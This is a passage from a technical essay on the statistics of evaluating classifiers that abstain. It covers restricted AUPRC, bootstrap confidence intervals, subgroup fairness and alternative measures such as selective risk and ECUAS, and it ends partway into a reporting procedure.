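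The bound also requires independent predictions. One hundred X-rays from ten patients contain less information than one hundred from different patients, since a model that misreads one image of a patient is likely to misread the others. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the sample size by $1+(m-1)\kappa$, where $m$ is the number of images per patient and $\kappa$ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between patients. With $m=10$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the 100 images count as 53, and the limit rises from 3% to about 5.5%. If the model always classifies a patient's images all correctly or all incorrectly, the 100 images count as ten and the limit is 26%. When the model has made no errors, correctness doesn't vary, so $\kappa$ has to be estimated from other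 data.

The sample must also come from the distribution of interest. For example, three thousand correct predictions at one hospital do not bound the error rate at another.

Finally, developers must fix the threshold and the model before looking at the labels. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, each with a true error rate of 3%, and scores each on its own 100 confident predictions. The chance that at least one model gets all 100 right is 62%. A developer who reports only that model will conclude that its error rate is below 3%. Restricted AUPRC has a similar problem built in, because the labels determine where it stops.

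One solution is to choose the threshold on one dataset and test it on another. *When should we trust the annotation?* does this for a system that identifies molecules. It chooses the threshold with SGR, the algorithm Geifman and El-Yaniv used for their guarantees, then measures the selective risk on held-out data. SGR tries several thresholds on the same data and divides the allowed 5% chance of failure among them. With 10,000 labelled examples it tries up to 14, which raises the upper limit on the error rate when all $n$ predictions are correct from $3/n$ to $5.6/n$.

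### Putting an interval on the score

When there are some errors, the bootstrap gives an interval for restricted AUPRC itself. It estimates how much the score would vary between test sets by drawing new ones from the existing data:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Sort the sample again, recount the positives, and recompute $K$ and the score.
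3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as a 95% interval.

Boyd, Eng and Page, in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (2013), recommend drawing the positives and negatives separately, which keeps the prevalence the same in every sample. For model B, this means drawing 12 correct and 8 wrong predictions each time. B's score at $\rho=0.25$ then depends only on how often its one confident error appears:

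| Copies of B's top error | Share of samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.38 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0.32 or less |

The 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00 for B and from about 0.75 to 1.00 for A. If positives are correct predictions, drawing them separately also holds the model's accuracy fixed, so drawing from all inputs together is better when the accuracy is uncertain too.

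Even these intervals are probably too narrow. In simulations by Boyd, Eng and Page, bootstrap intervals for the full AUPRC contained the true value less than 95% of the time, especially with few positives. The number of positives matters, not the size of the test set, so 200 patients with 20 cases of pneumonia are a small sample. With a recall limit of 0.25, only the five highest-ranked cases enter the average.

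Better results came from the simple formula $\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where $\hat\theta$ is the AUPRC and $n$ is the number of positives. Replacing $n$ with $K$ does not make this formula suitable for restricted AUPRC, because the true variance is about twice the formula's value when errors are rare and fall at random in the scored region.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence interval methods on 19 models and 12 medical image classification tasks. The percentile bootstrap described above was the most robust method overall. One of the exceptions was average precision computed for each class and then averaged, for which the bootstrap's coverage approached 95% unusually slowly. Most of the severe failures in classification came from datasets with classes of unequal size. The region scored by restricted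 AUPRC usually contains few negatives, so there is reason to expect unreliable intervals there too.

If the inputs come in groups, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. Anglin simulated 20 people with about 30 texts each. Drawing people and keeping all their texts gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Drawing people and then drawing again from each person's texts raised this to 94.7%.

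### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap can only reuse errors that the test set contains. If a model's first 1,000 predictions are correct and it reaches the recall limit at the hundredth, practically every bootstrap sample scores 1.00, so both ends of the interval are 1.00. André and colleagues call such single-point intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about unobserved data. The simple formula for AUPRC also gives a zero-width interval when the score is 1.

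For ordinary proportions, Anglin's remedy is to add one made-up success and one made-up failure before drawing the bootstrap samples. In simulations with 10 to 250 cases, this raised coverage to at least 95%, even when the true proportion was 0.95 and the ordinary bootstrap's coverage was usually too low.

The remedy doesn't carry over directly to restricted AUPRC, because the score depends on where the made-up error is ranked. With 100 correct predictions to find, an error at rank 1 lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.96, while an error just before the last correct prediction lowers it by only 0.0001. The data don't show which position is more realistic. It is better to report the number of scored predictions and the zero-error limit beside the 1.00. For 100 correct predictions, that limit is an error rate of 3%.

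### Comparing two models

Two models tested on the same inputs often do badly on the same ones, so a test set with many hard inputs lowers both scores. A paired comparison removes much of this shared noise. Agnimo and colleagues do this for AUROC by computing both scores on identical bootstrap samples and taking a 95% interval for the difference. *Comparison of precision-recall curves*, a page in the manual for the statistics program MedCalc, describes a similar bootstrap for the difference in area when both curves come from the same cases.

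The same method works for restricted AUPRC. If both scores have a standard error of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8 across samples, the standard error of their difference is 0.019, compared with 0.042 if each score came from a separate test set.

At $\rho=0.25$, model A leads model B by 0.36, but 20 inputs are too few to establish that A is better. B makes one confident error, and 36% of bootstrap samples drawn from all inputs leave out that input. In those samples B scores 1.00, so A can't be ahead. The 95% interval for the difference must therefore include zero, regardless of how the two models' errors overlap.

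Detecting a small difference between two good models takes far more data. Suppose the models have error rates of 1% and 2% throughout the scored region, so their true scores are 0.99 and 0.98. With separate test sets, each model would need about 4,600 scored predictions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 60% accuracy and a recall limit of 0.25, getting that many scored predictions takes about 30,000 test inputs per model. A paired comparison on the same test set takes fewer if the models tend to make the same errors.

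When there are very few errors, a simple count is easier to interpret than a bootstrap. The evaluator fixes a threshold for each model in advance so that both accept about the same share of inputs, then counts the inputs on which only one model accepts a wrong prediction. If the models are equally good, each such input is equally likely to count against either one. A split of five to none, in either direction, would then happen by chance 6% of the time, and six to none 3% of the time. A difference of three or four confident errors is therefore weak evidence, even in a test set of 50,000.

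### Saturated confidence scores

More data don't help if the model gives its most confident predictions the same score. This can happen with maximum softmax probability, which rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit is far enough above the others. With two classes, the gap must be about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which introduced FD-Shifts, found that rounding affects published comparisons. Storing logits in 16 bits to save disk space made maximum softmax probability much worse at ranking errors. Even in the default 32 bits, rounding lowered the AUROC of a vision transformer, a large and confident network, by 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.47% on BREEDS. An older, less confident network was barely affected. The paper recommends converting the logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before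 the softmax.

Rounding is especially harmful to restricted AUPRC because the ties are all at the top of the list. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy gives 40% of its inputs a confidence of exactly 1, and 99% of those predictions are correct. This group contains 44% of the model's correct predictions. If the software counts tied predictions together, the score is 0.99 at every recall limit up to 0.44. The score no longer measures which predictions within the group are safest, and no threshold can accept fewer than 40% of the inputs.

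If the software instead keeps tied predictions in file order, a bootstrap that preserves this order won't show how much the score depends on it. Averaging the score over random orders of the tied predictions removes that dependence but can't restore the lost ranking. Counting the distinct confidence values in the scored region is a quick check for saturation.

### Choosing the recall limit after seeing the results

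Any model whose most confident prediction is correct scores 1.00 at some recall limit, because the limit can be set just before the model's first error. A researcher who tries several limits and reports the best score will therefore overstate the model's performance. Boyd, Eng and Page found a similar bias in a method that draws the precision-recall curve through the points with the best performance on the test set. The method still overestimated the area under the curve with 10,000 examples, and they compare it to using the test set during training.

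Comparing two models at several recall limits also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the models are equally good and a researcher makes five independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Scores at different recall limits share their top predictions, so the comparisons aren't independent and the actual chance would be between 5% and 23%.

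A researcher who can't set the limit in advance can choose it on one half of the data and report the score on the other half. Another option is to keep all the limits and use a wider confidence interval for each. With five limits, 99% intervals keep the chance that any of them misses the true value to at most 5%. If all $n$ predictions are correct, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from $3/n$ to $4.6/n$, so the researcher needs about 50% more predictions to get the same bound.

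## Which errors and which people does the score leave out?

A restricted AUPRC of 1.00 describes only the top of the ranking, even when it covers thousands of predictions. A model can get this score by assigning high confidence only to easy cases and abstaining on every hard or rare one. It can also get this score if it confidently classifies sick patients as healthy, or if it makes predictions for most people but abstains on a particular group.

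### Easy cases and confident all-clears

*Not Just How Much, But Where* tests abstention on 7,948 photographs of the retina. The model sorts them into four grades of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. About 70% of the eyes are healthy. The model grades 79% of the photographs correctly, and healthy eyes make up 86% of those correct predictions. The model almost never recognizes the mild grade.

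When correct predictions count as the positives, reaching a recall limit of 0.25 requires about 1,580 correct predictions. The model labels 5,447 healthy eyes correctly, so healthy eyes alone could fill the scored region. In that case, a score of 1.00 would not show that the model can recognize disease.

Counting sick patients as the positives removes that problem but creates another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have pneumonia, and a detector ranks 25 of them first and the other 75 last. Its restricted AUPRC at $\rho=0.25$ is 1.00, while its full AUPRC is about 0.25. If a radiologist reads every image the detector doesn't flag, the low ranking of those 75 patients does little harm. If the hospital also lets the detector clear patients on its own, all 75 go home untreated. Restricted AUPRC is 1.00 in both cases. Scoring the all-clears as a second list, with healthy patients as the positives,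 would reveal the mistake, because the 75 sick patients would be at the top of that list and lower its score at $\rho=0.25$ to 0.89.

### Missed cases among accepted predictions

The retina study's main safety measure is the critical false-negative rate. The two most serious grades need treatment, and the measure covers only the eyes with those grades that the system accepts:

$$\text{critical false-negative rate}=\frac{\text{accepted eyes needing treatment that the model labels as not needing it}}{\text{accepted eyes needing treatment}}$$

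The study compares ten rules for choosing which photographs to pass to a doctor. One of them targets the serious grades directly. The network grades each photograph 30 times with random variations in its weights. For each serious grade $k$, the rule computes

$$C_k=\frac{\text{variance of the grade's probability}}{2\times\text{mean of the grade's probability}}$$

and defers the photographs for which the larger of the two values is highest. Dividing by the mean matters for rare grades. A probability that averages $\mu$ can't have a variance above $\mu(1-\mu)$, so variance alone would make the model look settled about any grade it considers unlikely.

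The table shows three of the rules at 80% coverage. The first row follows from the study's counts of each kind of error.

| Rule for abstaining | Accuracy | Critical false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 79.4% | 36.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 43.9% |
| Entropy (spread of the probabilities) | 84.2% | 40.1% |
| Larger $C_k$ of the serious grades | 82.7% | 30.2% |

Of the ten rules, maximum softmax probability gave the best accuracy and the worst false-negative rate. That rate was even higher than with no abstention, because the rule deferred a larger share of the serious cases the model had caught than of those it had missed. According to the study, deferring every case from the minority classes gives high accuracy but poor safety.

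The false-negative rate also has a weakness, because it depends on how many sick patients the system defers. Of the 1,777 eyes needing treatment, the $C_k$ rule accepted 1,293 and missed about 390, while entropy accepted about 1,030 and missed about 410. The rates differ by ten percentage points, but the numbers of missed eyes differ by only about 20. Most of the gap arises because entropy sent more of the sick eyes to a doctor, which shouldn't count against it, so the number of missed patients should be reported with the rate.

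The best rule also depends on the model. For an ordinary network with parts randomly switched off to vary its predictions, entropy had the lowest false-negative rate at 80% coverage, 29.4%, compared with 39.0% for the $C_k$ rule.

### Groups in which positives are common

A score for one target class can still neglect some of the people in it. McDermott and colleagues prove that AUPRC favors improvements in groups where positives are common. They start from the identity

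$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence, FPR is the false positive rate, and the average runs over the scores $t$ of the positives. AUROC is one minus the average of FPR without the denominator. The denominator is the share of inputs that score above $t$. It is tiny near the top of the list, so false positives there count most.

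Their theorem concerns two groups and a model that is calibrated for the group with the lower prevalence of positives. A correction swaps a positive with the negative ranked immediately above it. As positives in the low-prevalence group become rarer, the probability that the most valuable correction lies entirely within the other group approaches 100%. This happens because calibrated scores must average to the prevalence $\pi$, so at most a share $\pi/t$ of the group can score above $t$. At 1% prevalence, for example, at most 2% of the group can score above 0.5. As prevalence falls, fewer of the group's members can appear near the top of the list, where corrections are worth most.

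McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. When they repeatedly made the correction that raised AUPRC most, the higher-prevalence group improved far more. Choosing corrections by AUROC improved both groups about equally. In a more realistic version, they generated random reorderings of nearby predictions and kept the best one at each step. Selecting by AUPRC then made the ranking within the low-prevalence group worse than at the start. These simulations had only 100 or 200 people per group, so the low-prevalence group had just one or two positives.

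They also trained models on four real datasets, covering income, repeat offending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. When prevalences differed more, a high AUPRC was more strongly associated with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group than a high AUROC was. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence.

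A recall limit should make the bias stronger. Fixing ranking errors past the limit no longer changes the score, while fixing those before it counts for more because the score divides by $\rho$. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 200 positives in one and 20 in the other. At $\rho=0.25$, the detector has to find 55 positives, and the first group can supply all of them. If the detector ranks the first group's 200 positives ahead of everyone else, its restricted AUPRC is 1.00 however badly it orders the second group. Full AUPRC would penalize that bad ordering slightly and could fall as low as 0.92.

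The theorem assumes calibration, which distribution shift often destroys. If a model becomes overconfident about the low-prevalence group, that group's false positives rise to the top of the list, and restricted AUPRC penalizes them heavily but still ignores the group's missed cases. The theorem also doesn't apply directly when positives are defined as correct predictions. A group's "prevalence" is then the model's accuracy on it, which can't approach zero in a calibrated two-class model because its confidence in the predicted class is never below 50%. The weighting is the same, though, so the score favors groups that the model already classifies well.

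McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC for distributing scarce help among several populations, even though the highest-ranked cases matter there too.

### Abstention can widen gaps in accuracy

Abstention can also be a source of unequal treatment. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect tubes instead and miss the patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients most need a diagnosis because they may still be untreated.

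Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets but often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy. When the model compared the meanings of paired sentences, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. When the model identified hair color in celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell.

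Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For bell-shaped margins and a broad family of similar symmetric distributions, they prove that raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if the model is right on at least half of the group at full coverage, and decreases it otherwise. For illustration, suppose signed margins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered at 1 for 90% of people and at −0.25 for the other 10%:

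| Overall coverage | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 84% | 40% |
| 50% | 91% | 96% | 32% |
| 15% | 97% | 99% | 23% |

The last row has a recall of 0.18, and AUPRC restricted to that recall would be above 0.96. Yet the smaller group, a tenth of the population, has about three quarters of the errors among accepted predictions.

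Jones and colleagues separated this effect from the gap that existed before abstention by building a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. As a remedy, they tested training the model to minimize its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. This made full-coverage accuracy more equal across groups, and abstention then helped the worst group consistently. The training requires group labels for each example, which developers often lack.

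*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so passing uncertain cases to people is not a neutral fix. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) found similar patterns in newer models that classify photographs by comparing them with captions. Their groups are based on image backgrounds rather than people, and one dataset consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes. With simple captions and the logit margin as the score, lowering one model's target coverage from 90% to 70% cut the overall error rate from 27.9% to 24.6% but raised the worst group's error rate from 57.2% to 60.8%.

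Coverage can be as uneven as accuracy. With more detailed captions, another of their models answered 70% of all photographs but only 44% of those in its least-covered group. A low error rate in a group can therefore mean that the model left most of the group unanswered. Sahoo and colleagues prove that a single threshold gives every group equal coverage, wherever it is set, only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group.

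### Abstention as a pretext

Someone could also create these gaps on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model uncertain about these applicants and sends them into a long review that many will abandon, so regulators see few outright refusals.

The researchers show how to train such a model. Outside the targeted group, it learns in the usual way. Inside, it learns to give the correct label a probability of only

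$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and to share the rest equally among the other labels, where $C$ is the number of labels. With two labels and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the correct one gets 60%. The model still picks the right label but looks unsure of it, so a strict threshold rejects the whole group.

They tried this manipulation on loan data, targeting people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before and 91.8% after, and accuracy within the targeted group stayed just below 94%, so an accuracy audit would not detect the change. Restricted AUPRC would probably miss it too, because the targeted applicants, about 2% of the data, drop out of the top of the confidence ranking and other correct predictions take their places.

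Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check the model's calibration on a reference dataset, which can expose the lender because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can show that the results come from its real model without revealing the model. The check took 0.42 seconds per loan application but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for a large image model. It works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest lender's model can also be badly calibrated.

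### What group-level checks cost

A defender of restricted AUPRC can argue that computing the score separately for each group reveals most of these problems. If each group has its own recall limit, the other 200 positives in the earlier example can no longer mask how the model performs on the 20. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) plots performance curves by group with bootstrap intervals.

The main drawback of testing each group separately is the amount of data required. At 60% accuracy and a recall limit of 0.25, each group needs its own 2,000 test cases to show that fewer than 1% of confident predictions are wrong. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random sample would need 100,000 patients to include 2,000 from that group. Combining two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups gives 40 groups, which need 80,000 test cases even if the developer can recruit equally from each. *Towards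 Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) observes that fairness evaluations of abstention typically cover only coarse groups, which leaves differences between smaller subgroups unaddressed.

Comparing the groups' scores also requires correcting for prevalence. According to *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier does badly, AUROC should identify these subgroups more consistently than AUPRC, which varies with prevalence. *meval* offers a rescaled AUPRC meant to remove this dependence, but the rescaled score can be undefined in small samples with few positives, which are common for minority groups.

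A limit on each group's abstention rate would expose the dishonest lender and stop a system from refusing most of a group. But it can also force the system to give bad answers. In the example with normal margins, the system answers 52% of the larger group and 33% of the smaller one at 50% overall coverage. Raising the smaller group's coverage to 52% would add 75 right answers and 114 wrong ones per 1,000 members. The system would also need to know each person's group when deciding whether to answer.

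Changing the confidence score avoids that requirement, but it has drawbacks too. On the bird photographs, Sahoo and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the largest logit. At a target coverage of 80%, the shortfall of the least-covered group shrank from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, while the overall error rate rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On photographs of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the margin instead would have made coverage at least as even, with no more errors.

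*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tests a method that abstains on predictions that look discriminatory as well as on uncertain ones. On Wisconsin data about repeat offending, the method reduced the differences between demographic groups in false positives, false negatives and positive decisions. It reduced them more with a looser test for discrimination, which counts more predictions as unfair. At a fixed coverage, abstaining on more unfair predictions means abstaining on fewer uncertain ones.

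## What should be reported beside it?

A restricted AUPRC should come with the selective risk and coverage at the threshold the system will use, measured on the original data and on each shifted dataset. The score itself contains no threshold, ignores everything past the recall limit, and depends only on the order of the predictions. Several other measures cover what it leaves out:

| Measure | Question | Failure it exposes |
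|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at a fixed coverage | If the system answers this share of inputs, how often is it wrong? | Errors just past the recall limit |
| Coverage at a fixed risk | How many inputs can it answer within a tolerated error rate? | A model that can't reach the required accuracy |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | If the system keeps nearly all the good inputs, how many bad ones get in? | Bad inputs that score higher than the least confident good ones |
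| Retention curve | How much error remains if an expert handles the rest? | Poor predictions outside the confident top |
| Bounded rejection models | How often is the system wrong on familiar inputs, if it must also keep unfamiliar ones out? | Good detection of unfamiliar inputs that hides poor classification |
| ECUAS | What does it cost to treat the confidence scores as probabilities? | Overconfidence and underconfidence |

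### Fixed coverage and fixed risk

If a hospital's radiologists can read only 40% of its X-rays, the model has to handle the other 60%, and the hospital needs to know the selective risk at 60% coverage. If the hospital has a maximum error rate instead, it needs to know the largest coverage at which the model stays within that rate. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes these as the two options when nobody can put a cost on abstaining.

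Coverage at a fixed risk can show that a model is unusable for a given purpose. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its accuracy on the images it accepted never rose above 95%, however many it declined. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

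Galil and colleagues also describe two hypothetical stock-market models. One is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. The other is right 40% of the time, and it reports 60% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. An investor who tolerates a 1% error rate can't use the 95% model at all, but can use the 40% model, which gives error-free predictions at 40% coverage. Restricted AUPRC is also higher for the 40% model (1.00 versus 0.95), but AURC ranks the 95% model as better.

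Selective risk at a fixed coverage is easy to compare before and after a shift. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, measured accuracy at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted copies of its images:

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.4% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning on held-out data | 99.1% | 61.9% |
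| Training the network to be unsure about held-out images it got wrong | 98.0% | 64.1% |

The last method, which is their own, was the worst of the three before the shift and the best after it.

Papers should report accuracy at full coverage beside these figures, partly so that readers can check them. For softmax confidence on tissue images from familiar hospitals, Choi and colleagues report 81.5% accuracy at full coverage and 92.0% at 90% coverage. These can't both be correct for the same models, because a model that is right on 81.5% of all inputs can be right on at most 81.5/90, or 90.6%, of the predictions it accepts at 90% coverage.

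A fixed-coverage figure on shifted data doesn't show whether a threshold chosen earlier would still give that coverage. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), for example, sets its thresholds on the unlabelled test inputs. In *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022), realized coverage missed its target on several datasets, including a set of loan records where it missed with every type of classifier tested.

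### Measures at the 95% end

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is common in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. For one CIFAR-10 network, Choi and colleagues found an average false positive rate of 30.9% with softmax confidence and 33.2% with the energy score, although the energy score had the slightly better AUROC.

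An evaluator can also treat correct predictions as positives and errors as negatives, and measure the false positive rate when at least 95% of correct predictions are accepted. To reach that level, model A has to accept all 20 predictions, including all eight errors, so its false positive rate is 100%. Model B accepts 13 predictions, including one error, so its rate is 12.5%. This measure is useful for evaluating a system that must answer almost everything, but of little use for evaluating the top 15% or 20% of a ranking.

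Retention curves are also most useful for systems that rarely abstain. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses them in a benchmark of weather forecasting, translation and vehicle motion prediction. An error-retention curve shows the average error that remains as an expert answers more of the least certain inputs. If every answer is either right or wrong, this is the generalized risk curve, as with the oracle version of the prediction-rejection ratio, so the area under it is AUGRC.

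Malinin and colleagues point out that error-retention curves can depend more on how good the predictions are than on how well the model ranks them, especially when most errors are about the same size. They therefore add an F1-retention curve. The evaluator first decides which predictions are acceptable, such as temperature forecasts within one degree, and then computes

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{acceptable predictions retained}}{\text{predictions retained}+\text{all acceptable predictions}}$$

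They report F1 at 95% retention because they don't want their systems to reject more than 5% of inputs. F1 is a poor measure for a system that rejects many more. Model A's first three predictions are all correct, but accepting only those gives an F1 of 0.40, because the other nine correct predictions count as missed. Accepting all 20 predictions, eight of which are wrong, gives 0.75.

### Limits on precision and recall

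Unfamiliar inputs create two separate jobs for a selective predictor: keeping those inputs out and avoiding mistakes on the familiar ones. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, propose models that cover both. One of them, the bounded precision-recall model, looks for the classifier $h$ and acceptance rule $c$ that solve

$$\min_{h,c}R^S(h,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi(c)\ge\phi_{\min},\quad\kappa(c)\ge\kappa_{\min}$$

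The recall $\phi$ is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts. The precision $\kappa$ is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar, whether or not the system classifies them correctly. The selective risk $R^S$ is the error rate on accepted familiar inputs only.

This precision therefore differs from the precision in restricted AUPRC when correct predictions are the positives. No answer to an unfamiliar input can be correct here, so the share of accepted predictions that are correct is $\kappa(1-R^S)$. With a precision of 90% and a selective risk of 12.9%, only 78% of accepted predictions are correct.

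The best acceptance rule uses the score

$$s(x)=r(x)+\mu\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

and accepts inputs for which it is low. Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier would be wrong if the input were familiar, $p_O$ and $p_I$ are the distributions of unfamiliar and familiar inputs, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two jobs.

A simulation shows why the score needs both terms. The inputs are points on a line, from three familiar classes. A quarter of all inputs are unfamiliar and lie close to the center of one class, where the classifier is fairly confident. The task requires a precision of at least 90% and a recall of at least 70%:

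| Acceptance score | Selective risk | AUPRC, familiar inputs as positives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error only | Unable | 0.92 |
| Likelihood ratio only | 15.7% | 0.96 |
| Both, fixed balance | 14.3% | 0.95 |
| Both, best balance | 12.9% | 0.96 |

The likelihood ratio alone ties for the best AUPRC but has the highest selective risk of the three scores that meet the requirements. "Unable" is also worth reporting, since an average would hide it.

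On real images the gain was smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, combining softmax confidence with neighbor distance gave a selective risk of 0.652%, compared with 0.665% for distance alone and 0.676% for softmax alone. The combination avoided one or two errors per 10,000 accepted images.

This precision, like any other, changes with the mix of inputs. When the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, an evaluator can limit the false positive rate instead, as in another of the 2023 models. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) limits the share of all inputs that the system may reject. This limit suits a fixed number of reviewers, but if 30% of inputs are unfamiliar and the system may reject only 20%, it has to accept some unfamiliar ones.

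All these measures need examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the results may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar input. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal acceptance rule from familiar data alone. A report should therefore name the unfamiliar data it used.

### ECUAS

Restricted AUPRC and AURC both stay the same if a model squares all its confidence scores. In *ECUAS_n*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) consider this a major flaw in AURC, because people who see a confidence score may treat it as a probability. They propose the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems (ECUAS) instead.

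It starts from Chow's costs, rescaled so that an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $\gamma$, which is $1/x$ in the earlier notation. A user who believes the model's confidence $q$ accepts a prediction when $1-q\le\gamma$. The user then pays 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or pays $\gamma$ for abstaining. Since $\gamma$ differs between users, ECUAS integrates the cost over all values from 0 to 1, with a weight proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. For $n=0$ and a large number of classes, the cost of one prediction is

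$$C_0=(1-q)-\ln(1-q)\;\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}]$$

and for $n>0$ it is

$$C_n=(1-q)^{n+1}+\frac{n+1}{n}\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}]$$

ECUAS$_n$ is the average over the test set, and lower is better. The first term comes from users who abstain and the second from users who accept a wrong answer.

| Confidence | Right, $n=0$ | Wrong, $n=0$ | Right, $n=1$ | Wrong, $n=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
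| 50% | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.01 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.00 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.00 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With $n=0$, users for whom an error is as bad as $x=10$ to $100$ abstentions get as much weight as those with $x$ from 1 to 10. With $n=1$, all users with $x$ above 10 together get only a tenth of the weight. As $n$ grows, ECUAS approaches the ordinary error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

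ECUAS is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the lowest expected cost by reporting its true probability of being right. In the two-class version of the two-hospital example, a model that always reports 50% confidence scores 1. The pneumonia detector scores 0.26 at the first hospital and 1.76 after the shift to the second, even though its AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors is 0.80 at both. At the second hospital, taking the detector's confidence at face value is therefore worse than guessing at random.

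Estienne and colleagues found similar gaps between the measures in real models. Recalibrating an overconfident CIFAR-100 network nearly halved its ECUAS$_0$, from 0.97 to 0.50, where 1 is the score of a system that always outputs the class frequencies. Its AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092. They also compared two confidence scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 trivia questions. The probability of the generated answer gave an AURC of 0.025 and an ECUAS$_0$ of 0.27, while a confidence the model wrote out as a number gave an AURC of 0.024 and an ECUAS$_0$ of 0.46.

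The choice of $n$ can change which confidence measure does better, so researchers should fix it in advance, as they should $\rho$. For the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answer probability did much better than the written number at $n=0$ (0.21 against 0.50) but slightly worse at $n=1$ (0.121 against 0.113).

ECUAS is also the wrong measure for some users. Its three-class version gives the 95% stock-market model a better score (0.27) than the 40% model (0.87), even though an investor who sets a threshold of 50% confidence would never lose money with the 40% model. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit users who choose a threshold empirically and don't need to interpret the scores. At $n=0$, a single wrong prediction with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the average infinite. Softmax rounding can produce such predictions, so a report should include how the software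 handles them.

### A reporting procedure

1. **Fix the recall limit and the costs.** Choose $\rho$ and the cost ratio $x$, or a maximum selective risk, before seeing any test results. If users' costs differ, give a range.
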